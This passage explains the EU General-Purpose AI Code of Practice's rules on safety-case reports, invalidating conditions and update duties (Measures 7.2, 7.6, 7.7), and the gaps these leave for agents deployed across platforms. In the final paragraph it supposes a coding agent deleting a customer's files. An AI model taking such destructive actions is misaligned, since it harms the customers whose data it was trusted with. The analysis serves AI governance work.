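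### What the EU code of practice requires

European rules now give some developers a reason to write these conditions down. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed that chapter. The Act's obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission starts enforcing them.

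Measure 7.2 of the code, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires a developer's report on its model to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the developer's safety margins. The report must also list invalidating conditions, which the code describes as the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.

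Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if a listed condition occurs or if it has other good reason to think that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include giving the model more tools, integrating it into systems in new ways, and serious incidents or near misses. The developer must make the update within a "reasonable" time, but if it deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must complete the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. Reports on a company's most capable models generally need an update at least every six months.

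The requirement is valuable because it makes leaving out a foreseeable condition a specific failure by the developer. It would also have addressed a complaint from reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, who wanted to know what would make the case invalid. But Measure 7.2 does not require developers to say who will watch for each condition, how they will detect it or when the evidence expires. A developer could satisfy the wording with "the safeguards become less effective", which nobody could check. Adding the model entry's fields would make such a list much more useful.

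The code also leaves a gap for agents that run on many platforms. It covers systemic risks from the model, such as help with large-scale attacks, so a developer need not list a condition that would only let a coding agent delete one customer's files. The report goes to the AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, and Measure 7.7 does not require the developer to show it to customers. A company that installs the agent may never see the conditions that would invalidate the developer's justification. It can ask for a contract that requires the developer to disclose the relevant conditions and notify it when one occurs.
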